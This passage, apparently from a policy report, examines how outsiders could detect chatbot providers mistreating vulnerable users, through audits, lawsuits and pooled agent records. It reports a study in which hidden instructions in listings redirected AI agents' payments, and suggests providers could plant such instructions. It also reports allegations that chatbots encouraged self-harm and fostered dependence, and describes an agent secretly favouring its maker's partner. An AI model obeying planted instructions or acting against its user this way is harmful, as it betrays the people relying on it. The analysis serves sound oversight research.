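Staff can then explore the clusters on a map and colour them by measures such as the share of requests the model refused. In a trial with almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the earlier search for worse treatment among 1,000 groups would cost less than $6,000.

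Anthropic mostly used Clio to study what users were doing. For example, it found a network of automated accounts that produced spam, although none of their individual conversations broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety filters and found that they often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV. Checking the filters is closer to an audit of how the provider treats its users. An auditor could go further and have Clio's model record whether the chatbot pressed a user to stay, then compare users who seemed lonely with those who didn't.

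The model that reads the conversations will make mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of exploitative conversations but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations are exploitative, it flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Someone then has to read about 1,100 conversations to find those 90, which is still far fewer than 100,000.

Clio's privacy protections also make small groups harder to see. If a group supplies 0.1% of those 100,000 conversations and the provider exploits it in one out of ten, the sample contains ten exploitative conversations. With a minimum cluster size of 50, Clio would drop them even if they all landed in one cluster. A sample of 500,000 would contain about 50, but Clio normally groups conversations by topic, so they could still be scattered across many clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour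 is absent and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour.

Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group sizes when it uses the tool to investigate abuse. A small number of authorised staff can then trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic therefore already has a version of Clio that can reveal small groups, but uses it to look for users who break the rules, not users the company treats badly.

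Outsiders have since gained some access. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and in August 2026 presented a pilot that lets external researchers run studies on Claude usage data. Outside testers brought in by Anthropic couldn't identify any users from the results. Annamalai and colleagues still consider the protections insufficient because they don't guarantee privacy.

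Another system, URANIA, does offer formal privacy guarantees. Such guarantees generally limit how much any one person's data can change the published result, which also makes it harder to detect mistreatment of only a few people.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator inside the company can read the model's instructions and product test results as well as the logs, so she can look for evidence that someone chose to treat a group badly. In the earlier goodbye message example, she could find out whether the team knew that all the extra time came from lonely users.

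An evaluator can also use a provider's data about its users. *Privacy Tip #512* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that forty state attorneys general claim in the Character.AI case that the company stores and analyses chat content, inferred ages and what users disclose about their emotions and health. With such data, she could compare distressed users with others directly.

The company's age labels may be wrong, though. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21.6 million US accounts had a declared age under 18, but the states think the company probably misclassified many other children as adults. An audit limited to declared minors would miss those children, and the company's restrictions for minors don't apply to them either.

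Inside access deters exploitation only if the findings can become public. Suppose the evaluator reports only to managers, who quietly end a scheme when she finds one. That helps those users, but the company suffers no reputational loss, so λ is effectively zero. The company keeps what it had earned and risks nothing by trying another scheme. An evaluator therefore needs the right to publish what she finds or take it to a regulator. She should also not depend on the company's goodwill for her next contract.

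### Who draws the sample

A provider that draws the sample itself can leave out the exploitative conversations. If these are 0.1% of the total, it has to remove very few to make the sample look normal. A safer method is for the provider to first hand over a numbered list of all conversations, without their content, and for the auditor to then pick numbers at random.

The provider's list of conversations may be incomplete. The auditor can check it against conversations that volunteers have saved. If the provider left out 5% of conversations at random, checking 59 saved conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if it left out only the conversations of exploited users, volunteers whom it treats well would find nothing missing, so the auditor would again have to recruit people from quiet groups.

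An audit may exclude some conversations from the start. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of Clio's published results, including companies that build their own products on Claude. An exclusion like this can also leave out a lonely person using a companion app built on another company's model, who can't look after themselves the way a large corporate client often can. The app's maker would need a separate audit.

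### Records that a company can erase

A provider could also delete incriminating conversations before an auditor arrives. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* uses a model to show how much harm this possibility does even when most firms are honest. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never deletes records. An opportunistic firm can supply low quality and then delete the record of that round. High quality costs it b, and deletion costs c, which is less than b. Customers see the remaining records, but not how many the firm has deleted or how long it has been in business.

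An opportunistic firm with n good entries can lapse, delete the evidence and still have n good entries. Let V(n) be the value of its future profit at that point. It makes the effort only if

δ[V(n + 1) − V(n)] ≥ b − c.

Each further good entry must therefore noticeably raise the firm's value. That value has a limit, so the firm will keep up the effort only if it can earn full trust within a limited number of rounds.

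Customers, however, are slow to trust a record that the firm may have edited, and they have good reason to distrust a short clean one. If firms last 1,000 rounds on average, only about 1% of honest firms have fewer than ten entries at any given time. Suppose 90% of firms are honest, and half of the opportunistic ones have fewer than ten entries because they keep deleting their lapses. Then only about 15% of the firms with such short records are honest.

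The longer firms last, the longer a record has to be before customers trust it. Eventually the required record is longer than an opportunistic firm is willing to build. Its average profit then falls close to what it would earn if nobody trusted it, even if only a small share of firms are opportunistic. Honest firms can't restore the incentive to build a record by choosing how much of their own records to show. Whatever they choose, a long-lived opportunistic firm does no better than it would if customers saw no records at all.

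The result depends on customers not being able to see deletions. A provider could make them visible by numbering its conversations and sending an outside party a digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the log. In the model, any visible gap would expose a dishonest firm, because honest firms never delete anything. In practice, conversations can also go missing for innocent reasons, since users delete their own chats and companies erase old data to protect privacy. But an auditor can compare how often gaps occur in different groups of users. If 3% of most users' conversations are missing and 10% of one group's are, the auditor can ask the company to explain the difference.

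In the Character.AI bankruptcy, the states want all users to have a chance to delete their data before any sale. That would protect users' privacy, but it could also destroy the best record of how the company treated them, unless an auditor took a sample first. A court can order a company to preserve and hand over its logs, but usually only after someone has sued.

Audits are particularly useful when a company has little future profit to lose from another scandal. Character.AI was in this position before it filed for bankruptcy. CNA reports that it was losing between $8 million and $9 million a month. Its active users were still spending an average of two hours a day with its chatbots.

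### What current rules and pledges cover

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to what companion chatbots say in individual conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Someone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

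From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This number is hard to interpret, because a chatbot that fails to recognise half of its suicidal users will make fewer referrals than one that recognises them all. An auditor could look for missed cases by sampling conversations in which the chatbot made no referral. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

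The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities can apply to individual conversations, but it doesn't require providers to search their logs for violations. For high-risk systems under the Act, such as those that screen job applicants, providers must record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months. Most ordinary chatbots are not in that class. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

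Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These harms need not be catastrophic, but slightly worse answers for Welsh speakers would be unlikely to qualify.

Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so it doesn't reach ordinary mistreatment of users either.

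The pledges that AI companies made in September 2026 also have a different purpose, which is to control how fast the industry develops more powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to do this. He committed Anthropic to the first, which was to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

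Evaluators checking whether a new model is dangerous may never ask whether lonely users get worse treatment than others. Once they have access to the logs, they could also review a random sample of 3,000 conversations a month with little extra work. But a pledge about the pace of AI development doesn't require either company to let them.

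## Lawsuits and discovery over companion chatbots

A court can order a company to hand over records that it could refuse to show an auditor. During the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, each side can compel the other to produce relevant records, so a bereaved family may get to read logs and internal emails that no outside researcher has seen. Since 2024, families and US states have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, delusions or violence. None of the suits described here had ended in a verdict by early December 2026, so most of the information from them about the chatbots is still allegation.

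### From a private chat to a public record

The lawyers in a case usually learn far more than the public does.

| Stage | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Preservation** | A company that expects a suit has to stop deleting relevant records | Nothing |
| **Complaint** | The plaintiff sets out her allegations, often with quotations from chats | Her side of the story, minus any redactions |
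| **Discovery** | Each side hands over records and answers questions under oath | Nothing directly |
| **Protective order** | The judge limits who may see those records and how they may use them | Little more than that the records exist |
| **Sealing** | One side asks the judge to keep parts of the court file secret | Whatever the judge refuses to seal |
| **Trial** | Each side tests the other's evidence in open court | Most of the evidence, and a verdict |
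| **Settlement** | The parties end the case by agreement, often on secret terms | Usually nothing new |

The public hears a lot at the start of a lawsuit, when nobody has tested the evidence, and may then hear nothing for years. If an expert for the plaintiffs found in the logs produced in discovery that a company gives lonely users worse answers, the protective order would normally forbid her to tell a journalist. She could put the finding in a court filing, but the company could then ask the judge to seal it.

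Preservation comes first because a provider could otherwise erase the evidence. For several months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep even the chats that users had deleted. But the duty to preserve begins only when a company has reason to expect a suit. Users who never notice they are getting worse service give it no such reason, so their chats may be gone by the time anyone asks for them.

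### What one user's log can prove

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged him. A federal court in Florida allowed her main claims to proceed in May 2025. Lawyers still disagree about whether the court treated the chatbot as a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it did so because her claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left the question open.

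A judge at this early stage assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. The Indian Express reports that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, settled in January 2026. The parties did not publish the terms at the time, and no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and quoted at length from chats they had found on his phone. OpenAI replied in November that the parents had quoted selectively and that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public could not check either account against them.

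Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, and OpenAI had admitted the month the suit was filed that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A jury with the whole log could determine what ChatGPT wrote, but it would have more trouble deciding whether those answers caused the boy's death, since nobody can know what he would have done without them.

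Some plaintiffs sue without having the full chat history. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions and that OpenAI had declined to provide his full chat history. The estate knew of some chats because Soelberg had posted videos of them online. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court about three weeks later. A judge let that case continue in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

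The claim that OpenAI withheld the logs is also an allegation, and withholding them wouldn't show that they contain anything damning. A company may have privacy reasons for refusing to give one person's chats to another person's estate. The dispute still shows how little someone without the user's password can learn before discovery begins.

Distance makes this even harder. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family went three months without information while Lebanese authorities examined his devices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family eventually found American lawyers, and the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced their suit in October.

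The family alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and brought up dark ideas unprompted. His father told the broadcaster KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Even if the count is right, no one can tell from his log whether a more cheerful teenager who mentioned the same book would have had a different conversation.

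### Why other people's chats matter

One user's log can't show that the company treated her worse than others, but injury suits can succeed without that comparison. A family suing over a defective product has to show that the chatbot was dangerous to their child, whether or not it was equally dangerous to other children. The family could win millions without anyone learning whether the chatbot behaves worse with lonely teenagers.

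Plaintiffs still have some reason to ask for other users' chats. If a chatbot had given similar answers to earlier users, and the company knew, that would help show negligence. American courts often allow evidence of similar accidents for this purpose. But a search for similar accidents will collect more bad conversations, and testing whether the chatbot treated users selectively requires good conversations as well.

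Kentucky has already brought other users' chats into court. In January 2026 its attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI, alleging that the company had put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The company said that user safety was its highest priority and that it had been in regular contact with Coleman's office for months, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026).

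Before it sued, Coleman's office obtained company documents under a confidentiality agreement, so it had to black out parts of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). In a motion filed with the complaint, the state's lawyers argued that publishing such material immediately might make the targets of future investigations reluctant to hand over their own. The agreement helped the state get the evidence early, but the public had to wait nine months to see it.

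Coleman filed the unredacted version in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, Kentucky alleges that one chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starvation, and that another encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. The filing also quotes a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help center that a chatbot had become aggressive and urged them to kill themselves. The public learned of this complaint 19 months after the company did, and probably would not have learned of it without the lawsuit.

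The Indian Express notes that it isn't clear how the quoted chats came about. Some may have come from investigators posing as users, as in the audits with test accounts. Even if every chat came from a real child, the state's lawyers chose which ones to quote, so the selection can't show how often such conversations happened or whether children fared worse than adults.

In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI on the same day: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. This is closer to selective exploitation than an injury claim is, because the states compare the service with what OpenAI led the public to expect. They also allege that OpenAI used flattering, human-like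 models as part of an effort to make users dependent, which would benefit the company.

A state can ask for records about all of its residents, and it doesn't need a bereaved family to start a case. The eight complaints also mention poor tax advice, which few people would sue over on their own. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may each decide what OpenAI has to hand over. But the eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text, so they will probably seek much the same material.

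### A sample of 20 million logs

A copyright case provides the best evidence that a court can compel a company to hand over a cross-section of everyone's chats. News organizations and authors are suing OpenAI in New York for training ChatGPT on their work. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organizations asked for 120 million chat logs. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed.

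In October 2025, OpenAI changed its mind and proposed to hand over only the chats in the sample that a keyword search tied to the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. A keyword search would have given OpenAI control over which chats the plaintiffs saw, much as a provider has control over what an auditor sees when it draws the audit sample itself.

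Wang reasoned that even chats without copied text are relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the original works. Stein accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy, but thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect it.

A sample of 20 million logs would be very useful for finding small groups that are treated worse. A group that makes up 0.1% of users would supply about 20,000 logs if its members chat as much as other people, and the earlier search among 1,000 groups needed only 11,700 from each. At the price reported for Clio, having a model read all 20 million would cost about $10,000.

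It is unclear whether any plaintiff in an injury case has obtained such a sample, because lawyers can hold one under a protective order without the public hearing about it. A plaintiff could argue that ordinary chats show how ChatGPT usually responds to people in distress. But a wrongful-death case is about one person, while fair use depends partly on the effect on a whole market, so a judge might allow only chats that show signs of suicidal thoughts. That sample would be smaller and more relevant, but much more sensitive.

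Removing identifying details may also remove group labels that an investigator needs, such as whether a user has ever complained. The court could order the company to attach a few labels, such as age band and subscription type, though this would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

Lawyers can usually use a sample only for the purpose for which they obtained it. If the copyright lawyers came across evidence that ChatGPT treats some group of users unfairly, the protective order would probably prevent them from publishing it or sharing it with another plaintiff.

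### Unsealing the Tumbler Ridge chats

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content but hadn't told the police, and she had opened a second one. Victims, their families and the province are suing OpenAI in California.

The plaintiffs allege that an OpenAI safety team recommended referring the chats to the police and that the company's leaders overruled it to protect the brand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions don't put safety first. The company has said the chats didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk. Its chief executive, Sam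 Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police.

This isn't a case of selective exploitation, because the people killed were not the users and OpenAI had no obvious gain from the way ChatGPT answered the shooter. But if the plaintiffs are right about the company's motive, OpenAI was less open because it feared for its reputation. Companies that find a pattern of bad treatment in their own logs could react the same way.

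OpenAI asked the court to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, citing the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, as CityNews reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Corley noted that the police hadn't asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it.

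OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. If the Act covered chatbots, companies could use it to resist handing over other users' chats. Corley wrote that OpenAI had "not shown" that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, so another company could still succeed with the argument.

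She allowed redactions of instructions for making weapons but rejected the plaintiffs' own request to redact possible sexual content, explaining that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. She also thought blanket secrecy was particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations, including some that the magazine *Mother Jones* published in the autumn.

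Corley ordered the parties to file the complaints without most of their redactions on December 8, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The complaints contain passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected, and these passages may be only part of the log. Readers would need the rest of the log to judge whether ChatGPT usually behaved better with this user.

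British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had less success so far. The commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its practices and the shooter's chats, opened an investigation in June after the company didn't comply, and in September ordered it to produce the records. OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

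The province's suit followed 37 other US lawsuits over the shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. All of them concern the same user's chats, so even dozens of lawsuits may reveal how a chatbot treated only one person.

### Which harms reach a court

In February 2026, a San Francisco court brought twelve suits against OpenAI together before one judge. The lawyers' motion requesting this described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December, the group had grown to 33 suits, The San Francisco Focal reports.

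These cases are almost no evidence of how common the harm is. OpenAI estimates that a million or more people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their ChatGPT conversations, and we can't infer from thirty-three suits how ChatGPT usually treats them. Families sue when the harm is terrible, when they have found the chats, and when a lawyer thinks the case is worth the cost.

A small loss rarely meets the last of these conditions. Suppose a companion app uses guilt to get an extra $5 from each of a million lonely users. Together they lose $5 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $5. If they could sue together in a class action, a lawyer who kept a quarter of the money would earn $1.25 million.

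Companies can largely prevent this with an arbitration clause, in which users agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Such clauses often also ban class actions. OpenAI and Character.AI have had arbitration clauses in their terms of use. In September 2025, a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her family's case into arbitration by citing terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. An arbitrator can award damages, but hearings are private and discovery is usually much narrower.

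These clauses don't stop everyone. States enforcing their own consumer laws haven't agreed to the terms of use, and neither had Suzanne Adams or the schoolchildren of Tumbler Ridge. Lawyers have also learned to file thousands of arbitration claims at once, which is expensive for companies that have promised to pay the fees. The minimum damages in California's companion chatbot law make individual suits more attractive, but only for breaches of that law, and none of these routes helps users who don't know they have lost anything.

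Settlements keep more cases from reaching trial. The more a log would damage a company's reputation, the more the company will pay to keep it out of court. In the running example, a scandal that drives away a tenth of the provider's business costs it almost ten months' profit, so it would rather pay a family nine months' profit than let a jury read a log that would cause such a scandal. The family may also prefer money and privacy to years in court. The cases with the most revealing evidence may therefore be the least likely to reach a verdict.

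However, a settlement can't take back what a complaint has already made public, and a large group of suits is harder to keep quiet than one. In California's coordinated proceedings, the judge picks a case to go to trial first, and its result guides settlement talks in the rest. *Social Media Giants on Trial in California as Courts Revisit Tech Immunity* (Batt, 2026) describes how this worked for thousands of social media suits. Jury selection for the first trial began in January 2026, in litigation that went back to 2021. A chatbot company could replace its models many times in five years, and a verdict would then concern a system no longer in use.

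The San Francisco cases could also narrow if the court accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, to which the strict rules on defective products don't apply. The families would then lose some of their claims, and with them some of their grounds for demanding records about how OpenAI designed the chatbot. They could still argue that OpenAI was negligent.

### What lawsuits add to the provider's costs

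Lawsuits affect the provider's calculation in two ways: they raise the chance of exposure, and they add damages and penalties to the reputational loss. If exposure also leads to a legal bill of F, exploitation pays if and only if

G > δq[λπ/(1 − δ) + F].

In the running example, exploitation is profitable only if the monthly chance of exposure is below a certain limit. If exposure drives away only the affected 1% of users, a legal bill equal to one month's profit halves that limit, from about 1% to 0.5%. If exposure would drive everyone away, the same bill lowers the limit by only about 1% of its value. Legal liability therefore matters most when users who were treated well would stay, which is also when reputation protects victims least.

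Kentucky is asking Character.AI for $2,000 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 5,000 children, the penalty would be $10 million, slightly more than the company was losing each month before it filed for bankruptcy. The state also wants the company to give up its profits from the alleged conduct. Giving up those profits wouldn't alone make exploitation unprofitable, since a provider would still keep the profits from any scheme that nobody discovered.

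Lawsuits can greatly raise the probability of exposure even if very few victims sue. If a provider has 500 victims and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of suing in a given month, the chance of at least one suit is about 5% a month. In the earlier example, public complaints from the same number of victims almost never reached the threshold of 20. A log that the company had to produce in court is verifiable, so readers may need only one.

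But this holds only for harms that lead to lawsuits. If the provider gives the same 500 people slightly worse answers, their chance of suing is practically zero, and litigation adds nothing to q. A provider that wanted to exploit users with little risk to itself would spread small losses over many people and avoid anyone at risk of serious harm. Lawsuits may well push companies to do this, which would still be an improvement for the users in most danger.

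Companies seem to respond before any verdict. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The company was also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the suit may not have been the only reason. Kentucky alleges that children could still get in with a false birthdate.

Delay weakens the threat, but for most companies less than one might expect. If the loss comes two years after the exploitation instead of one month, a provider with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 gives it about a fifth less weight. If the provider also has a 5% chance of going out of business each month, the weight falls by about three quarters, because the company may be bankrupt before the court sees any logs.

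## Users' own AI agents as a monitoring network

A lawsuit usually begins with a victim who knows that something went wrong. Many users of AI services never find out, but their own AI agents might. These agents are programs that each act for one person, for example by shopping or booking travel, and they often have to deal with other companies' AI services. If each agent recorded these dealings in a shared pool and checked it before using the same provider again, its user could learn how the provider treats other users. Nobody seems to have built such a network, but several of its parts exist.

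### From one conversation to a change of provider

The network would work in six steps:

1. The agent saves each request and answer, with the time, the type of account and the model the provider advertised.
2. It attaches evidence that the exchange really happened.
3. It finds similar requests from other members, or arranges for several members to send the same one.
4. The pool combines the matched records and compares groups of users.
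5. It gives each provider a score for each group.
6. The agent looks up the scores before it next needs a service, and may choose another provider.

An agent can easily record its own dealings with a provider. But people talk to companion apps directly, so an agent would miss a chatbot that makes users feel guilty about logging off unless they let the agent read those chats.

The evidence is harder to supply. A provider could sign each answer with a cryptographic key, so anyone could later confirm that the text came from the provider unaltered. This would make a user's complaint verifiable, but it wouldn't prove which model wrote the answer. Cryptographic methods can prove that too, but Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that they need the provider's cooperation and are far too slow for large language models. One system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction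 by a model with only 68 million parameters.

Matching works best for requests that many people make in nearly the same form, such as the price of a flight on a given day. A question about somebody's divorce has no close match. The scores also have to be specific. For example, an agent that works for a Welsh speaker needs the score for Welsh speakers.

### What changes when agents do the reporting

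In the earlier example, 500 victims made about five public complaints a month, too few for anyone to believe them. If one in ten of those victims had an agent that recorded everything, the pool would contain records from 50 of them. It would also contain records from members who were treated well, which complaints alone don't provide, making it possible to calculate how often things go wrong in each group.

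Agents can also run planned comparisons like the Instacart study without anyone joining a video call. Hundreds of them could send the same question from different accounts in the same minute, then repeat the test the following week.

Agents could also switch provider together. *Algorithmic Consumers* (Gal and Elkin-Koren, 2017) describes shopping agents that automatically form coalitions of buyers to get better terms. In the running example, exploitation doubles the profit on 1% of users. If exposure would make only those users leave, exploitation is profitable as long as the monthly chance of exposure is below about 1%. If agents responded by moving 30% of all users to a rival, that limit would fall to about 0.03%.

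An agent that serves only its own user has no reason to leave a provider that treats her well. Users who want their agents to act together would have to instruct them in advance to leave any provider that cheats some group of users, much as guild members committed themselves to a boycott. Users might agree to this more readily than to an ordinary boycott, because the agent does the work of moving. Being able to take their chatbot's memory with them would also help. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, which describes a joint project with Consumer Reports, includes a protocol for connecting chatbots to separate memory managers.

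### Checking which model answers

The part of the network that works best so far is a statistical test of whether a service runs the model it advertises. Gao and colleagues ask the service and a reference copy of the model the same 25 questions, about ten times each. They measure how similar two answers to the same question are by counting the positions at which the text matches. Then they calculate

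distance = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets are about as similar as two from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, an investigator can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the distance.

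In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit, and it flagged 11. A flag means that the service's answers differ from those of the published model. The company may have compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly, so a flag doesn't prove that it swapped in a different model.

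Swaps were usually easy to detect in the simulations, but statistical power fell to 75% when the two models were the large and small versions of Llama 3.1. A provider that wants to save money unnoticed would probably make this kind of swap, to a smaller version of the same model.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 model services from three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to specially designed questions with the typical answers of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified don't disclose who runs them, so these results are weak evidence about established companies. The researchers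 warn that passing the test once doesn't show that a service will keep running the same model, but users' agents could repeat the test every week.

Neither team tested whether some users get a worse model than others, but Gao and colleagues' method can compare any two sets of answers. A pool could use it to compare answers from two groups of accounts without a reference copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. With 250 accounts in each group, each agent would need to ask only one extra question, which a provider would have trouble spotting.

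A difference between the groups wouldn't show which group got the worse answers, so someone would still have to grade the answers. Chatbots that remember their users may also answer differently for harmless reasons, but switching the memory off or using fresh accounts could hide how the provider chooses its victims.

### False ratings for a fraction of a cent

AI agents can already rate each other in public through ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. One registry lists agents, another collects ratings of them, and a third is for independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) examined the first few months of these registries on three blockchains, up to May 2026. It found more than 150,000 ratings, but the registry for independent checks wasn't running yet.

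At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers looked like part of a coordinated group, because their first funds came from the same source as another reviewer's. On Base, the blockchain with the most ratings, 87% of rated agents would have no valid rating left without these reviewers. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations and little real use.

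False ratings are cheap. Suppose an agent has n ratings that average m out of 100. To raise the average to a target τ, an attacker needs

n(τ − m) ÷ (100 − τ)

perfect ratings. With 20 ratings that average 85, ten fake ones raise the average to 90. On Base, a rating typically costs about a quarter of a cent, so the attack costs less than three cents. The registry doesn't even enforce a maximum or minimum score of the usual kind. A single rating of about −155,000 could have brought the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, down to zero.

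Xiong and colleagues recommend counting a rating only if it refers to a verifiable transaction, using the median instead of the average, and limiting each reviewer's influence. Attackers must control about half the ratings to move a median to any value they like. Reviewers could also put down a deposit that they lose if a rating turns out to be false.

Signed answers would stop a rival from adding invented bad answers to a pool of chat records. A rival could still ask a question a hundred times and submit only the worst genuine answer. Assigning the questions in advance can prevent this by making missing answers easy to notice.

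False praise from the provider is harder to prevent. The provider holds the signing key, so it can create thousands of accounts and sign any number of excellent conversations with them. Requiring a paid subscription wouldn't help, because the provider would be paying itself. The requirement would also exclude real users with free accounts. The pool therefore needs its own way to check that its members are real people.

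### Agents that take the first offer

Good records help little if agents choose badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. The customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, asked about prices and services, and paid for what they chose.

Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

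Some businesses posted fake awards or reviews, or hid instructions to the customers' agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and hidden instructions often redirected all of these models' payments to the dishonest business. A chatbot provider could similarly hide instructions in its answers for a user's agent to record a good result.

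These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. An agent's developer could also require it to look up a provider's score before it accepts any offer. More importantly, the agents didn't learn from earlier deals, so the experiments can't show whether shared records keep businesses honest. Researchers could test this by adding a business that cheats only some of its customers, then letting the customers' agents pool their records.

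### Who the agent works for

The company that makes an agent may also run the service the agent is supposed to monitor. OpenAI, for example, has little reason to train its agent to collect evidence against ChatGPT.

An agent may also favour its maker's business partners. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls this the "agentic loyalty problem" and gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it for $450 and $425, but buys it for $450 because its maker has a deal with that seller. She may never learn about the cheaper offer. The agent's maker could therefore exploit users selectively too, so somebody would have to monitor the agents.

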